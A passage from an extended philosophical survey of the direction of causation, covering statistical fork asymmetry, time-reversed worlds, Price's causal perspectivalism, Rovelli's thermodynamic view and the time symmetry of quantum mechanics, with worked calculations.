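Janzing and colleagues also mention indirect evidence from machine learning. Some algorithms learn to predict one quantity from another using complete examples plus extra examples of the first quantity alone. If the first quantity causes the second, the extra examples shouldn't help, because the distribution of a cause contains no information about how it produces its effect. According to a meta-study they cite, the extra examples helped only when the algorithm was predicting causes from effects. This supports an asymmetry in ordinary data but does little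 to explain where it comes from. The theorem doesn't settle that either, since it applies the postulate to initial states and not to final ones. Janzing and colleagues justify this by arguing that things don't share information without a causal connection, but that reason already relies on causation.

### Single collisions

The fork asymmetry is a fact about statistics, so it may disappear in very simple systems. Let two balls of mass $m_1$ and $m_2$ collide head-on without losing energy. Over many runs, let their incoming velocities vary slightly and independently, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. Conservation of energy and momentum then gives the covariance of the outgoing velocities:

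$$\mathrm{Cov}(v_1',v_2')=\frac{2(m_1-m_2)(m_1\sigma_1^2-m_2\sigma_2^2)}{(m_1+m_2)^2}.$$

If one ball is three times as heavy as the other and the variances are equal, the outgoing velocities have a correlation of about 0.45, while the incoming velocities had none. So even a system of two balls shows an asymmetry. But if the masses are equal, the balls swap velocities, and the outgoing velocities are as independent as the incoming ones. The correlation also vanishes when $m_1\sigma_1^2=m_2\sigma_2^2$, which for molecules in a gas means that they have the same temperature. Yet it is odd to think that a collision stops being a cause when the balls have equal masses.

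Some critics describe a world that contains only two perfectly hard balls, one of which hits the other and makes it move. Papineau accepts the even stronger conclusion that there couldn't be causation in such a world, though we can imagine it, because causation consists in a structure that two balls are too few to have. Real billiard balls are different because countless small disturbances affect them and provide the independent inputs. Ismael similarly finds no asymmetry in the relation between individual events, only in the large-scale pattern they belong to.

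This is easy to accept for molecules in a gas at equilibrium, since a film of their collisions looks the same played forward or backward. It is harder to accept for laboratory experiments on single particles, where the experimenter's choice of a pulse clearly affects what the particle does next. A defender can reply that the choice is an independent input from a large-scale apparatus, and that the particle gets its causal direction from this wider system. But this reply assumes that the particle's earlier state is independent of the later choice, which some physicists question in quantum theory.

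The approach handles large events that involve no agents better than Loewer's does. When a star explodes in a lifeless galaxy, the light, particles and debris it sends out are all correlated because of the explosion, but the conditions that led to the explosion needn't be correlated with one another. The explosion therefore counts as a cause without being compared to a decision.

### Running the world backwards

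In a world that is our own history in reverse, ash and smoke would come together to form a house and a match. If causal direction depends on independence, causes and effects seem not to change places in that world. The philosopher Matt Farr argued in 2020 that, judging by the statistical pattern, the match is the cause of the fire in both worlds, although in the reversed one it comes after the fire.

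In *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal*, Williams (2022) rejects both this answer and the more common one that cause and effect swap roles. He argues that either the reversed world contains no causal relations at all, or our concept of causation is no guide to whether it does. He prefers the second, more cautious option. Both kinds of independence fail in the reversed world if we start from its earliest state. Particles with no shared past are strongly correlated, and their arrangement is so precisely tuned to the law that a slightly different law would ruin it.

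This makes the reversed world extremely fragile. If someone opened an office window, the displaced air molecules would miss the collisions needed to keep entropy falling. Ordinary behaviour would spread outwards from the window until entropy was rising everywhere. Since any ordinary intervention would have this result, Williams concludes that we can't make sense of claims such as "smoking causes cancer" in a world that stays reversed.

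But Elga's fried egg example shows that our own world is just as fragile in one direction. If we move a few molecules now and follow the laws *backwards*, our low-entropy past disappears too. We keep the low-entropy end of history fixed and let the change run towards the other end, rather than conclude that nothing here causes anything. If we do the same in the reversed world, opening the window makes ordinary, local differences towards its high-entropy end, which in that world is the past. This gives Farr's answer. Williams gets a different one because he lets the change run towards later times even where entropy is falling.

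Williams objects that on Farr's view effects would almost always precede their causes in the reversed world, which breaks the link between causation and time. Farr avoids this by treating the forward and reversed films as descriptions of a single world. Williams replies that Farr must then deny that momentum, spin and the direction of a magnetic field are real causal properties of a system at an instant, since they all change when we reverse the description. This is a serious problem for Farr's view. The objection about order is weaker, because anyone who derives causal direction from independence already thinks that it matches the order of time only contingently. That objection is strong only if "later" means something more than the direction in which entropy rises and records accumulate.

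## Does the direction of causation depend on the agents who use it?

When two balls of equal mass collide without losing energy, there is no rise in entropy or difference in correlations by which we could tell cause from effect. We still say that the collision changed the later velocities and not the earlier ones. The philosopher Huw Price thinks we supply this direction ourselves, because we decide before we act, a view called causal perspectivalism.

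### Deciding and finding out

The idea that the direction of causation depends on agents goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. In 1929 he wrote that a person's present action may be a sign of the past to other people, but that it is irrelevant to the past for the person who is still deciding what to do. He described the person's present action as, in a sense, "the only ultimate contingency".

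Price illustrates this with an example in *The practical arrow*. Suppose people who grew up in Berlin tend to crave a certain kind of doughnut. Anyone who sees a woman choose one can infer that she probably grew up there. But even if she has forgotten where she grew up, it makes no sense for her to choose the doughnut in order to have had a Berlin childhood.

To find out whether a Berlin childhood causes a particular craving in adulthood or the other way around, Price imagines an agent controlling each in turn. If parents decide to raise a child in Berlin, the craving still tends to follow, so the childhood causes the craving. If someone induces the craving in an adult, it no longer gives us reason to expect that the adult grew up in Berlin. In both cases the decision comes just before the thing decided on, replacing whatever would normally have led to it but leaving what follows unchanged.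 Price concludes that our actions lose their usual connections with the past because we deliberate before we act.

Price and Weslake use a similar example to argue against the idea that small changes in the present go with large differences only in the future. A tiny inscription on a silver medallion found in the sand might show that a famous captain died on that beach, so a small difference in the present can indicate a very different past. But if we engrave the inscription ourselves, it isn't evidence about the captain.

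The future can be open for an agent even if its act is determined. Rovelli (2024), in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, gives the example of a laptop that plays chess. Its program may be deterministic, but it still chooses between moves by comparing the games that might follow from them. The future is open for the program in the sense that its calculation treats several moves as possible.

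### Relative but not subjective

Price thinks the direction of causation depends on the agent's perspective without being a matter of opinion, just as whether a shop is on the left depends on which way you are facing. The difference is that we can't turn round in time, and he argues in *A Neglected Route to Realism about Quantum Mechanics* that this is why the direction of causation seems absolute. By convention, we hold the past fixed when we ask what would have happened if something had been different, but creatures who deliberate as we do can't adopt the opposite convention.

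Perspectivalism doesn't imply that lightning caused no forest fires before people evolved. We can describe a prehistoric fire from our own perspective, just as we can say which bank of a prehistoric river was on the left as one faced downstream. The correlations between lightning and fires existed whether or not anyone was there. Price adds in *Foreign Perspectives on the Causal Realm* that we often discover this kind of relativity through science, when we realise that creatures in other circumstances would apply the same concept differently.

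Woodward objected that the theory Price developed with Menzies was implausibly subjective. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replies that the theory is closer to Woodward's account than Woodward believes.

Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, accepts much of Price's explanation of why we have causal concepts, but rejects the comparison of "cause" with words like "near" and "far". Anyone who can use "near" knows that what it applies to changes with the speaker's position, whereas people can use "cause" well without suspecting anything similar. If creatures elsewhere used "cause" for the reverse relation, we might say that they meant something else.

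She suggests a comparison with simultaneity instead. Before Einstein, people could say that two events happened at the same time without knowing that this depends on the observer's state of motion. In finding this dependence, physicists learned something about the world, not about what the words meant. This comparison is better, but it requires perspectivalists to say what stays the same when the perspective changes. Price says the pattern of correlations does. The remaining question is whether that pattern already has a direction before any agent looks at it.

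### A photon and a gate

Price's most persuasive examples involve single particles. In one, an atom in a distant galaxy emits a photon, which passes through a polarising filter there and another near Earth before a detector absorbs it. We assume that the photon's state between the filters depends on the setting of the distant filter, which it has already passed, and not on the setting of the one ahead. But if the physics is the same in both directions of time, nothing about the photon's journey explains why we treat the two filters differently.

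A simpler version has a microscopic gate between an emitter and an absorber. The gate is open, the photon goes through, and entropy doesn't change. We say that closing the gate would have prevented the photon's arrival, but not its emission.

The laws only rule out a photon getting from the emitter to the absorber through a closed gate. If we imagine the gate closed, we must either keep the emission and give up the arrival, or keep the arrival and suppose that the photon came from somewhere else and the original emission never happened. Both histories obey the laws. We choose the first, which has the same past, because we treat the past as given when we deliberate.

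Like the frictionless pendulum, the gate counts against the idea that a rise in entropy marks every causal link. It is less effective against the view that causal direction comes from independence, because that view is about many runs and not just one. Suppose a coin toss sets the gate in each of 1,000 runs, and the emitter fires in 80 per cent of them:

| Gate | Runs | Photon emitted | Photon arrives |
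|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Closed | 500 | 400 | 0 |

The gate's setting is independent of the emission but not of the arrival, an asymmetry in the data that we can describe without mentioning agents. If we ran all the films backwards, the last two columns would swap.

Price and Weslake can ask why we count only interventions that are independent of what came before, when in principle we could look for settings that are independent of what comes after. They answer that we are agents who intervene from the past. But there is also a physical answer, which is that coins and emitters in our surroundings produce tables like this one and not the reverse. The photon still has no causal direction of its own, but gets one from its relation to something larger, which could be the apparatus or the people using it.

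### Rovelli's two routes

Rovelli (2022), in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, thinks the direction comes partly from the world and partly from us, and that both parts depend on the entropy gradient. His argument has five steps:

1. A stone falls into a calm pond and makes ripples. To ask what would have happened without the stone, we have to hold the pond's history fixed either before or after the impact.
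2. If we keep its past, the pond stays calm. If we keep its future, ripples spread out from a point that nothing hit, so the water must already have been moving in just the right way to produce them.
3. Mechanics allows both histories, but the one with the same future requires dissipation to run backwards, which we never see. This gives the stone's effect a direction.
4. When two particles collide without dissipation, neither alternative is less plausible than the other. We still say that the collision caused the later velocities, and here the direction comes only from us.
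5. We remember the past and act on the future because we are dissipative systems ourselves, so our direction also comes from the entropy gradient.

The third step depends on the stone having far more energy than the thermal motion of a water molecule. The typical scale of thermal energy at room temperature is $kT$, and a 10-gram stone dropped from a metre has about $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ times that. If the stone had only about $kT$, nobody could distinguish its effect from the molecules' thermal motion.

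Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, supports the last step with a simple model. A warm agent at temperature $T_a$ occasionally touches a cooler world at $T_w$, which consists of $N$ similar parts. Each contact passes heat $Q$ to one of the parts, which stays warmer than the rest for a while. The same large-scale past can therefore lead to $N$ different futures, and seeing which one happened gives us new information. Rovelli argues that a rise in entropy has to pay for this information. In matching units, the condition is

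$$Q\left(\frac{1}{T_w}-\frac{1}{T_a}\right)\ge k\ln N.$$

For an agent at 310 kelvin in surroundings at 300 kelvin to choose between two options, the heat $Q$ must be at least about $9 \times 10^{-20}$ joules. A choice requires more heat as the two temperatures get closer, and no choice is possible when they are equal.

The model shows how a temperature difference can make large-scale histories branch towards the future, but its warm objects lose heat to random neighbours without deliberating, so it doesn't explain how a creature comes to act for a reason. It also assumes that heat flows from hot to cold, but heat can flow the other way if the two bodies are already correlated, as the experiment with chloroform showed.

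Rovelli claims that the entropy gradient is the only source of causal direction, because nothing else in physics is asymmetric in time. But he uses "second law" broadly enough to include the assumption that the microscopic state is otherwise typical. That assumption provides the independence that makes heat flow from hot to cold. So his premises are sufficient, but they include more than the entropy gradient.

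Rovelli also disagrees with Price about how much depends on deliberation. He thinks deliberation may be why we think in causal terms, but that we can then use those terms without it. A meteorite that makes a crater on the Moon counts as an agent in his weak sense because we ignore the history that brought it there.

### A machine that learns causes

If causal direction depends on agents, it should be possible to define an agent in physical terms. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, describe an agent as a machine that occupies a limited region and uses a low-entropy supply of energy to stay out of equilibrium. It has sensors, actuators that act on its surroundings, a memory that records what both do, and a learning system that finds relations between the records.

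In one example, a machine fires particles at a small hill. Slow particles roll back, while fast ones go over the top and are lost. The machine fires both kinds equally often at first, but each returning particle earns it a reward, so it learns to fire mostly slow ones. An outside observer who can't read the machine's records sees only that the particle source's entropy has fallen and that the source now heats its distant surroundings more slowly. The machine's records show that firing a slow particle is a way to get a particle back.

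The machine's inputs and outputs differ physically. A sensor normally stays in a low-energy state until something outside raises it to a higher one, while an actuator stays in a high-energy state and gives up energy when it acts. In a film run backwards, they swap roles. Neither is perfectly reliable. An actuator that is ten times as likely to be in its high state as in its low one fails about once in eleven attempts, and making it more reliable requires a better supply of low-entropy energy.

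Milburn and Shrapnel also estimate how much experience the machine needs. Suppose it has two switches, and each of the four possible settings either does or doesn't produce a reward. There are 16 possible rules. To be at least $1-\delta$ confident that a rule that fits all the data is wrong no more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, the machine needs

$$N\ge\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\ln16\right)$$

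trials. For 95 per cent confidence and at most 10 per cent errors, that is 58 trials.

To find out what causes what, the machine has to do something and detect what changes. Sensors alone would not be enough. The temperature and light readings of a rover on Mars rise and fall together, but this doesn't show that either causes the other.

The model avoids Woodward's complaint that theories based on agency give human beings a special status, since nothing in it is human. But Milburn and Shrapnel also make the stronger claim that causal relations *are* relations between a machine's internal records. This is hard to accept, because a machine with a faulty sensor could then never be wrong about causes, only different from other machines. More plausibly, the records represent a pattern outside the machine. Milburn and Shrapnel also acknowledge that their machine can choose its actions at random,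 so the model is too simple to explain what it is for an agent to control its actions.

### A universe with two futures

In a Gold universe, entropy rises to a maximum and then falls again towards a low-entropy end. Any creatures living in the later half would probably remember what we call the future and plan for what we call the past. They would think that events we call later cause events we call earlier. Price argues that their perspective would be as good as ours, and that the possibility of such creatures is enough to make the direction of causation relative to an agent's perspective. Milburn and Shrapnel report that he calls a version of this argument a "trump card" for perspectivalism.

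The argument shows that such a universe would have no single direction of causation, but not that agents determine the direction in each half. As in Farr's reversed world, the statistical pattern in the later half would make a match the cause of a fire even if the creatures there had never existed.

Dummett made a similar point in 1964 by imagining intelligent trees that can observe the world but not act on it. If they watched a world running in reverse, they would see an apple start rolling for no apparent reason, gather speed, bounce and leap up onto a branch. They could make sense of this only by looking at what happened later. So Dummett thought that creatures with no experience of acting could still discover a direction of explanation, though he accepted that our full concept of a cause depends on agency.

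The gate is a better test if we put it at the midpoint of a Gold universe, where entropy is level. Suppose a photon travels between an atom in our half and an atom in the other half, where agents have the opposite direction of time. We say that our atom emitted the photon and theirs absorbed it, and they say the opposite. If a chance event had closed the gate, we would say that the photon never reached them, and they would say that it never reached us. Perspectivalism handles this kind of case best, because nothing about the photon or the gate favors either description, and each side's choice reflects its own direction of time.

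### Acting forwards on something that runs backwards

An agent who faces the future might still be able to affect the past. Suppose pressing a button today were correlated with having won yesterday's lottery, even when a coin toss decided whether we pressed it. We would still face the same direction in time, but we could use the button to win. The direction we face therefore can't fully explain why we have no such buttons.

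Price's explanation works for the doughnut but not for the button, whose connection with the lottery survives the coin toss. Something about the world has to explain why we never find such connections on a large scale. Adlam, for example, adds a physical rule that the output of a signalling process can be an input only to processes that point the same way in time.

Price treats it as an open empirical question whether anything in the past depends on what we do. We could act to break an earlier event's supposed connection with our action, but only if we could find out about the event before acting. Suppose a photon's present state depended on the next filter it will meet, and the only way to check the state was to put a filter in its path. The check would itself be the next filter, so nobody could learn the state first and then choose a setting to contradict it.

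For such cases, Price proposes holding fixed only the part of the past that we could know about before acting. He uses this to argue that quantum theory may involve retrocausality. Perspectivalism therefore allows influence on the past but doesn't predict whether there is any.

### What entropy does for agents

Entropy therefore has a smaller role than in theories that find it in each step from cause to effect. Price and Weslake accept that the low-entropy beginning of the universe may explain why there are creatures who deliberate in one direction of time. That would not make it part of the meaning of "cause", just as it is not part of the meaning of "left" even though it may also explain why there are creatures who can tell left from right.

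This explains why the direction of causation matches the entropy gradient around us even when a particular process doesn't. In a spin echo, the nuclei go from disorder to order, but entropy still increases in the person who sends the pulse as they digest food and form memories. Rovelli imagines a universe in equilibrium with a separate observer watching it. The observer would still experience time as having a direction, but that direction would come from the observer's own dissipation, not from anything in that universe.

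Rovelli also suggests, more speculatively, that the macroscopic variables on which entropy depends might be the ones through which one physical system interacts with the rest of the world. The universe as a whole could then be in an ordinary state, and its entropy would have been low in the past only relative to systems like us. If so, even the entropy gradient that gives agents their direction would depend on perspective, much as the rotation of the sky does. Rovelli admits to being "a bit in love with" this idea, but he isn't sure it is correct and can see arguments against it.

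## Is quantum mechanics symmetric in time, and where does the asymmetry of its experiments come from?

The photon that passes through Price's gate has no causal direction of its own if the physics of single particles is the same in both directions of time. Quantum mechanics is our best theory of single particles, and its textbook rules don't look symmetric. Experimenters use these rules to predict a measurement's result from how they prepared the particle, but using them backwards can give badly wrong answers. Some physicists and philosophers conclude that the laws themselves are asymmetric. Others think the asymmetry comes from what experimenters know and control, and so ultimately from the low-entropy past.

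### States, evolution and measurement

The spin of an electron is one of the simplest quantum systems. We can measure it along any direction, and the result is always either up or down. If the result along the vertical direction, z, is up, measuring along z again immediately afterwards is certain to give the same result. Measuring along a horizontal direction, x, instead is equally likely to give either result.

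Barandes (2026), in *The ABL Rule and the Perils of Post-Selection*, sets out the textbook rules behind such predictions, which go back to Paul Dirac and John von Neumann. The state of a system is a vector of length one. For a spin, the vectors for up and down along z are at right angles to each other, and every other state is a combination of them. An electron that is up along a direction tilted from z towards x by an angle $\theta$ has the state

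$$|\theta\rangle=\cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,|{\uparrow}\rangle+\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,|{\downarrow}\rangle .$$

While the system is isolated, its state changes by *unitary evolution*, which works like a rotation. It keeps the lengths of all vectors and the angles between them the same, and it can always be undone. A measurement follows different rules. If the state is $\psi$, the *Born rule* gives the probability of a result whose state is $\varphi$ as

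$$|\langle\varphi|\psi\rangle|^2 .$$

The inner product $\langle\varphi|\psi\rangle$ measures how much two states overlap. Its size is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For two spin directions separated by an angle $\alpha$, the probability is $\cos^2(\alpha/2)$, which is 0.5 when they are 90 degrees apart and about 0.85 when they are 45 degrees apart. Immediately after the measurement, the system is in the state that corresponds to the result, a change called collapse.

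Reversing a quantum state means flipping its spins as well as its momenta, so that up becomes down. With this definition, unitary evolution is time-reversal invariant, apart from the weak-force exceptions. Measurement is harder to reverse, because once an electron has come out up along x, nothing in its new state indicates whether it was previously up or down along z. The textbook rules also don't define what counts as a measurement, and physicists disagree about whether collapse is a real event. If it is, it may be a lawlike arrow of time in its own right.

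### A measurement between two others

In 1964, the physicists Yakir Aharonov, Peter Bergmann and Joel Lebowitz proposed treating both ends of an experiment alike. Their rule, known as the ABL rule, applies to runs that start in a chosen state $\psi$ (preselection) and end with a chosen result $\varphi$ (postselection). It gives the probability of each result of a measurement made in between. Suppose that the possible results have the states $c_1, c_2, \dots$ and that nothing else changes the system. The rule then follows from the Born rule:

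1. The probability of getting $c_j$ from the initial state is $|\langle c_j|\psi\rangle|^2$.
2. The system is now in the state $c_j$, so the probability that it ends with $\varphi$ is $|\langle\varphi|c_j\rangle|^2$. Multiplying the two gives the probability that both happen.
3. We keep only the runs that end with $\varphi$, so we divide by the total probability of ending there by any route.

$$P(c_j\mid\psi,\varphi)=\frac{|\langle\varphi|c_j\rangle|^2\,|\langle c_j|\psi\rangle|^2}{\sum_k|\langle\varphi|c_k\rangle|^2\,|\langle c_k|\psi\rangle|^2}$$

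Swapping $\psi$ and $\varphi$ leaves the formula unchanged.

For example, take 1,000 electrons that start up along z, and keep only those that end up along x:

| Direction measured in between | Up, and kept | Down, and kept | Total kept | Share of kept runs with up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 500 | 0 | 500 | 1 |
| x | 500 | 0 | 500 | 1 |
| Halfway between z and x | 729 | 21 | 750 | 0.97 |

In the last row, about 854 electrons come out up along the halfway direction, and 85 per cent of these then come out up along x. The other 146 come out down along the halfway direction, and only 15 per cent of these then come out up along x.

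In the kept runs, a measurement along either z or x is certain to give "up", although no quantum state guarantees both results. The final result can add information because the initial state doesn't determine it. Aharonov's *A time symmetric formulation of quantum mechanics* describes this as a freedom to impose independent initial and final conditions.

According to Barandes, some later papers treated results of this kind as violations of the uncertainty principle. He thinks this confuses the properties of a single system with those of a selected group. Suppose we have identical fair coins that become 1 per cent darker each time they land on tails. If we toss each coin 100 times and keep only those that end at least 70 per cent dark, the kept coins will have landed on tails far more often than heads. Since the coins are fair, this imbalance comes from our selection.

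The table also illustrates a long dispute about what would have happened if someone had made a different measurement. Measuring along the halfway direction lets 750 electrons through, but measuring along z lets through only 500, so we can't keep the same group of electrons and imagine a different measurement on them. *The Nature of the Controversy over Time-Symmetric Quantum Counterfactuals* (2014) traces the dispute to this point. The derivation assumes that somebody actually made the intermediate measurement, but some later work held the group fixed and treated the measurement as variable. Kastner argues in *The Three-Box "Paradox" and Other Reasons to Reject the Counterfactual Usage* that a well-known paradox based on the rule disappears once we see that the conflicting properties belong to different particles.

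Barandes also denies that the rule is time symmetric. In his view it is symmetric only under reversing the order of the measurements. He compares this to restacking a deck of face-down cards in the opposite order, which is not the same as turning the deck over.

I think a simpler limitation matters more here. The formula treats the two ends alike because both are given, so it doesn't describe how an experimenter obtains them. If an electron comes out down along z at the start, the experimenter can flip its spin with a magnetic pulse, so all 1,000 runs can begin in the right state. But if an electron comes out down along x at the end, flipping its spin then can't change the finished run, and the experimenter has to discard it.

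### Penrose's beam splitter

Roger Penrose used an experiment to argue that the Born rule doesn't work backwards. A lamp sends photons one at a time towards a half-silvered mirror. Each photon either passes through to a detector or is reflected up to the ceiling. If the lamp emits a photon, the probability that the detector registers it is 0.5, as the Born rule predicts.

If the detector has registered a photon, the photon could have come from the lamp and passed through the mirror, or come up from the floor and been reflected. Using the Born rule backwards gives each route a probability of 0.5. But in any real laboratory the photon almost certainly came from the lamp, because floors don't emit visible light.

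Let $p$ be the probability that a photon comes from the lamp and not the floor, before we know whether the detector has registered it. By the ordinary rules of probability,

$$P(\text{lamp}\mid\text{detected})=\frac{\tfrac12\,p}{\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12(1-p)}=p .$$

The detection therefore gives no information about where the photon came from, and the answer depends entirely on $p$, which the Born rule doesn't provide. This is the main evidence that quantum mechanics is asymmetric in time. We can predict a result from the present state alone, but to infer what happened earlier we also need to know how likely each possible starting point was.

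The mathematical physicist John Baez replies that the asymmetry enters through our control of initial conditions, as do Price and the physicist Ken Wharton. We can turn on the lamp and keep the floor dark, but we can't similarly prevent photons from ending up on the ceiling. We can only discard the runs in which one does. If we do, the *forward* prediction fails too, because every photon the lamp emits in the remaining runs reaches the detector. Baez, Price and Wharton trace our control of initial conditions to the low-entropy past. Price and Wharton rely on the same control in *Taming Entanglement*, which treats the preparation of an experiment as preselection and proposes that this selection produces the correlations of entangled particles.

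A rough calculation supports them. If the lamp's filament is at 3,000 kelvin and the floor is at 300, the floor emits fewer than one photon of green light for every $10^{33}$ from an equal area of filament, so $p$ is practically 1. If the whole room were at 3,000 kelvin, the floor would glow as brightly as the filament, so $p$ would be about 0.5 and using the Born rule backward would give the right answer. So the backward use fails in a real laboratory because the lamp is hotter than its surroundings, which is an ordinary thermodynamic difference.

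### Does a symmetric theory need laws about the past?

The physicist Satosi Watanabe argued in the 1950s that quantum mechanics really is asymmetric in time. Holster (2003), in *The criterion for time symmetry of probabilistic theories*, defends him by challenging the test that physicists normally use. Let $T$ stand for reversing a state. The usual test for a theory with probabilities is whether

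$$P(s_2\text{ later}\mid s_1\text{ now})=P(Ts_1\text{ later}\mid Ts_2\text{ now}).$$

Quantum mechanics passes, because two states overlap as much as their reversals do. But both sides of the equation are about what comes later. Holster points out that if we reverse a statement about what follows a state, we get a statement about what came *before* one. He therefore proposes the test

$$P(s_2\text{ later}\mid s_1\text{ now})=P(Ts_2\text{ earlier}\mid Ts_1\text{ now}).$$

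He invents two theories in which the tests disagree. In one, a system in state A moves to B or C with equal probability, and from B or C it always returns to A. A film of this system looks the same played forward or backward, yet the theory fails the usual test, because the step from B to A has probability 1 and the step from A to B has probability 0.5.

The other theory passes the usual test but isn't symmetric. Its states form an endless branching tree, with each state connected to two above it and one below. The system moves to each neighbour with probability 1/3, so every step is as probable as its reverse. But two of the three moves lead upwards, so the system climbs by one level every three steps on average, and in a reversed film it would descend. Holster calculates that a system in any given state came from the state below with probability 2/3 and from each of the two states above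 with probability 1/6.

Holster thinks quantum mechanics resembles the tree. It passes the usual test, but its laws include no probabilities for the past. We can't simply add matching ones either, because experimenters can choose how a system starts. He also shows that symmetric probabilities would have an absurd consequence. For any two microstates $a$ and $b$,

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{P(a\wedge b)}{P(a)},\qquad P(a\mid b)=\frac{P(a\wedge b)}{P(b)},$$

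so if the left-hand sides are equal, then $P(a)=P(b)$. Every microstate would be equally probable, which is true only in thermodynamic equilibrium. Holster concludes that a time-reversed version of our universe would violate the laws of quantum mechanics.

In a reversed film of Penrose's experiment, photons leave the detector and always arrive at the lamp, although the Born rule predicts that half will go to the floor. So if the Born rule is a basic law about which outcomes follow from which states, the laws are asymmetric in time.

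However, the number of states in the tree doubles with each level, so the system climbs for much the same reason that a gas spreads through a room. Holster himself compares the tree to a thermodynamic system that never reaches equilibrium. Classical physics also gives correct predictions and false retrodictions if we spread probability evenly over the microstates, such as the retrodiction that the ice cube formed out of lukewarm water. Most people attribute these errors to a missing fact about the past, not to Newton's laws. Holster treats the quantum case differently because he assumes that quantum probabilities are fundamental. He acknowledges that his argument doesn't apply to a deterministic version of the theory such as Bohm's, but he regards that as a different theory.

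### Known beginnings and ignored endings

The alternative is to treat the Born rule as a way to infer what we don't know from what we know. Di Biagio, Donà and Rovelli (2020) develop this view in *The arrow of time in operational formulations of quantum theory*. They assume only that the rule works for predictions, and then calculate the probabilities for the past.

Suppose that a friend prepares an isolated system in one of $d$ states that are all at right angles to one another, lets it evolve by $U$, and then measures it. The friend tells us the result $x$, and we have to guess which state $a$ it started in. Since we know nothing else, we give each state a probability of $1/d$. The overall probability of $x$ is then also $1/d$, because the evolution is unitary. Therefore

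$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{|\langle x|U|a\rangle|^2\times\frac1d}{\frac1d}=|\langle x|U|a\rangle|^2=P(x\mid a).$$

The Born rule gives the right answer in both directions of time. Di Biagio and colleagues note that Einstein, Tolman and Podolsky pointed out in 1931 that quantum mechanics makes the past uncertain in a similar way to the future.

Many laboratory operations don't have this symmetry. For example, an experimenter can reset a qubit to 0 whatever state it was in. We can then predict with certainty that it will be 0 afterwards, but we can't infer anything about its earlier state from finding it in 0. One way to reset the qubit is to swap it with a second one that starts as 0, and then ignore the second qubit, which now holds the original state. The swap itself is reversible. The asymmetry arises because we know the second qubit's initial state and ignore its final one. If we knew its final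 state and ignored its initial one, we could work out the first qubit's past but not its future.

Any operation of this general kind is equivalent to a reversible interaction with a second system, where we know that system's initial state and ignore part of its final state. Di Biagio and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry comes from the questions we ask and the data we have, not from the quantum process.

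They explain another apparent asymmetry in a similar way. When we predict the results of two successive measurements, the choice of the second measurement doesn't affect the probabilities for the first, which physicists sometimes call "no signalling from the future". Likewise, when we reason backwards from known later events, the earlier of two unknown events doesn't affect the probabilities for the later one. In both directions, what happens further from our data doesn't affect what we should expect closer to it.

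This doesn't yet explain why people can send messages only to the future. To send a message with a qubit, you have to *choose* its state. Measuring the qubit puts it in a definite state, but the result is random, so you must either discard the qubits with the wrong result or correct them. Both methods increase entropy. Correcting a qubit means erasing the random result, and by Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat, or about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. So Di Biagio and colleagues attribute our control over initial states to thermodynamics.

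Their account seems right about isolated systems, but the symmetry isn't complete in practice. The backward probabilities match experiments only if someone makes the possible initial states equally common. Forward predictions usually succeed without anyone arranging the future, as long as nobody selects the results. Di Biagio and colleagues attribute this difference to the surroundings, which contain traces of the past and experimenters who can choose how a system starts. The explanation is then the same as in classical physics, relying on a special beginning and initial independence. They apply the same reasoning to the many-worlds interpretation, in which the state of the universe never collapses but divides into branches. The branches divide towards the future because systems were uncorrelated in the past.

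### What a fully symmetric quantum theory would lack

Operational quantum theory describes experiments by what an experimenter can do, such as preparing, changing and measuring a system. In *Time symmetry in quantum theories and beyond* (2022, published in *Quantum* in September 2026), Selby, Stasinou and colleagues study what it would take to make this theory symmetric in time. They represent each process as a box with inputs and outputs.

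In ordinary quantum theory, an experimenter can start with nothing and end with a system in many ways, one for each state they can prepare. But the only way to start with a system and be certain of ending with nothing is to discard it. Measuring the system doesn't add other ways, because the experimenter can't choose the result. Researchers in this field call a theory causal if it has only one way to discard each system, because this condition prevents signals between parties that shouldn't be able to communicate.

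Selby and colleagues use an earlier theorem that any time-symmetric theory with this property must also have the mirror-image property, that there is only one way to prepare each system. Ordinary quantum theory allows many ways to prepare a system, so it isn't time symmetric. Its reversal is a very different theory, in which each system has a single state that no process can change. This is the "eternal noise" in the title of Coecke, Gogioso and Selby's *The time-reverse of any causal theory is eternal noise* (2017).

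One way to restore the symmetry is to allow only processes that turn completely random states into completely random states. Selby and colleagues prove that the resulting theory is time symmetric. It still includes all unitary evolution, but each system has only one state, the completely random one, and no allowed process can copy a bit. Copying turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. If the original bit is random, the pair is never 01 or 10, so it isn't completely random and copying isn't allowed.

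This loss of copying is informative because a record is a kind of copy. We can restore copying by adding a second bit that is certain to start as 0, just as a blank bit made a record possible in the earlier two-bit example. So the symmetric theory lacks the ability to start with something known. In *Operationalism, Causality, and Quantum Theory*, Hardy (2026) proves that for simple operations, in which all the inputs come before all the outputs, a time-symmetric formulation is equivalent to the usual forward one.

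Another way is to pair each kind of system with a partner for which preparing and discarding swap roles. Selby and colleagues base this on Richard Feynman's idea that antiparticles are particles travelling backwards in time. They forbid signals between the original systems and the partners, since a signal could otherwise loop back and create a paradox. They prove that this theory is time symmetric too, though they present it only as a toy model of particle physics.

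The most radical approach drops the requirement that there is only one way to discard a system. Without other changes, this would make some "probabilities" greater than 1. For a qubit, connecting a process to itself in a loop can give 4. Selby and colleagues avoid this by changing either the processes or the rule for combining them. They obtain a theory with no basic difference between inputs and outputs, and show that several earlier attempts at a time-symmetric quantum theory are mathematically equivalent.

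### The memory needed to run a model backwards

Even if the laws are symmetric, a process might be easier to describe in one direction than the other. Thompson, Garner and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Asymmetry in a Quantum World*, compare how much information a model has to store in each direction. For a cannonball, we need only its present position and velocity to work out where it will go or where it has been. When a glass falls and shatters, we can predict the distribution of the shards from the glass's position, velocity and orientation, but to work backwards we may need to keep track of every shard.

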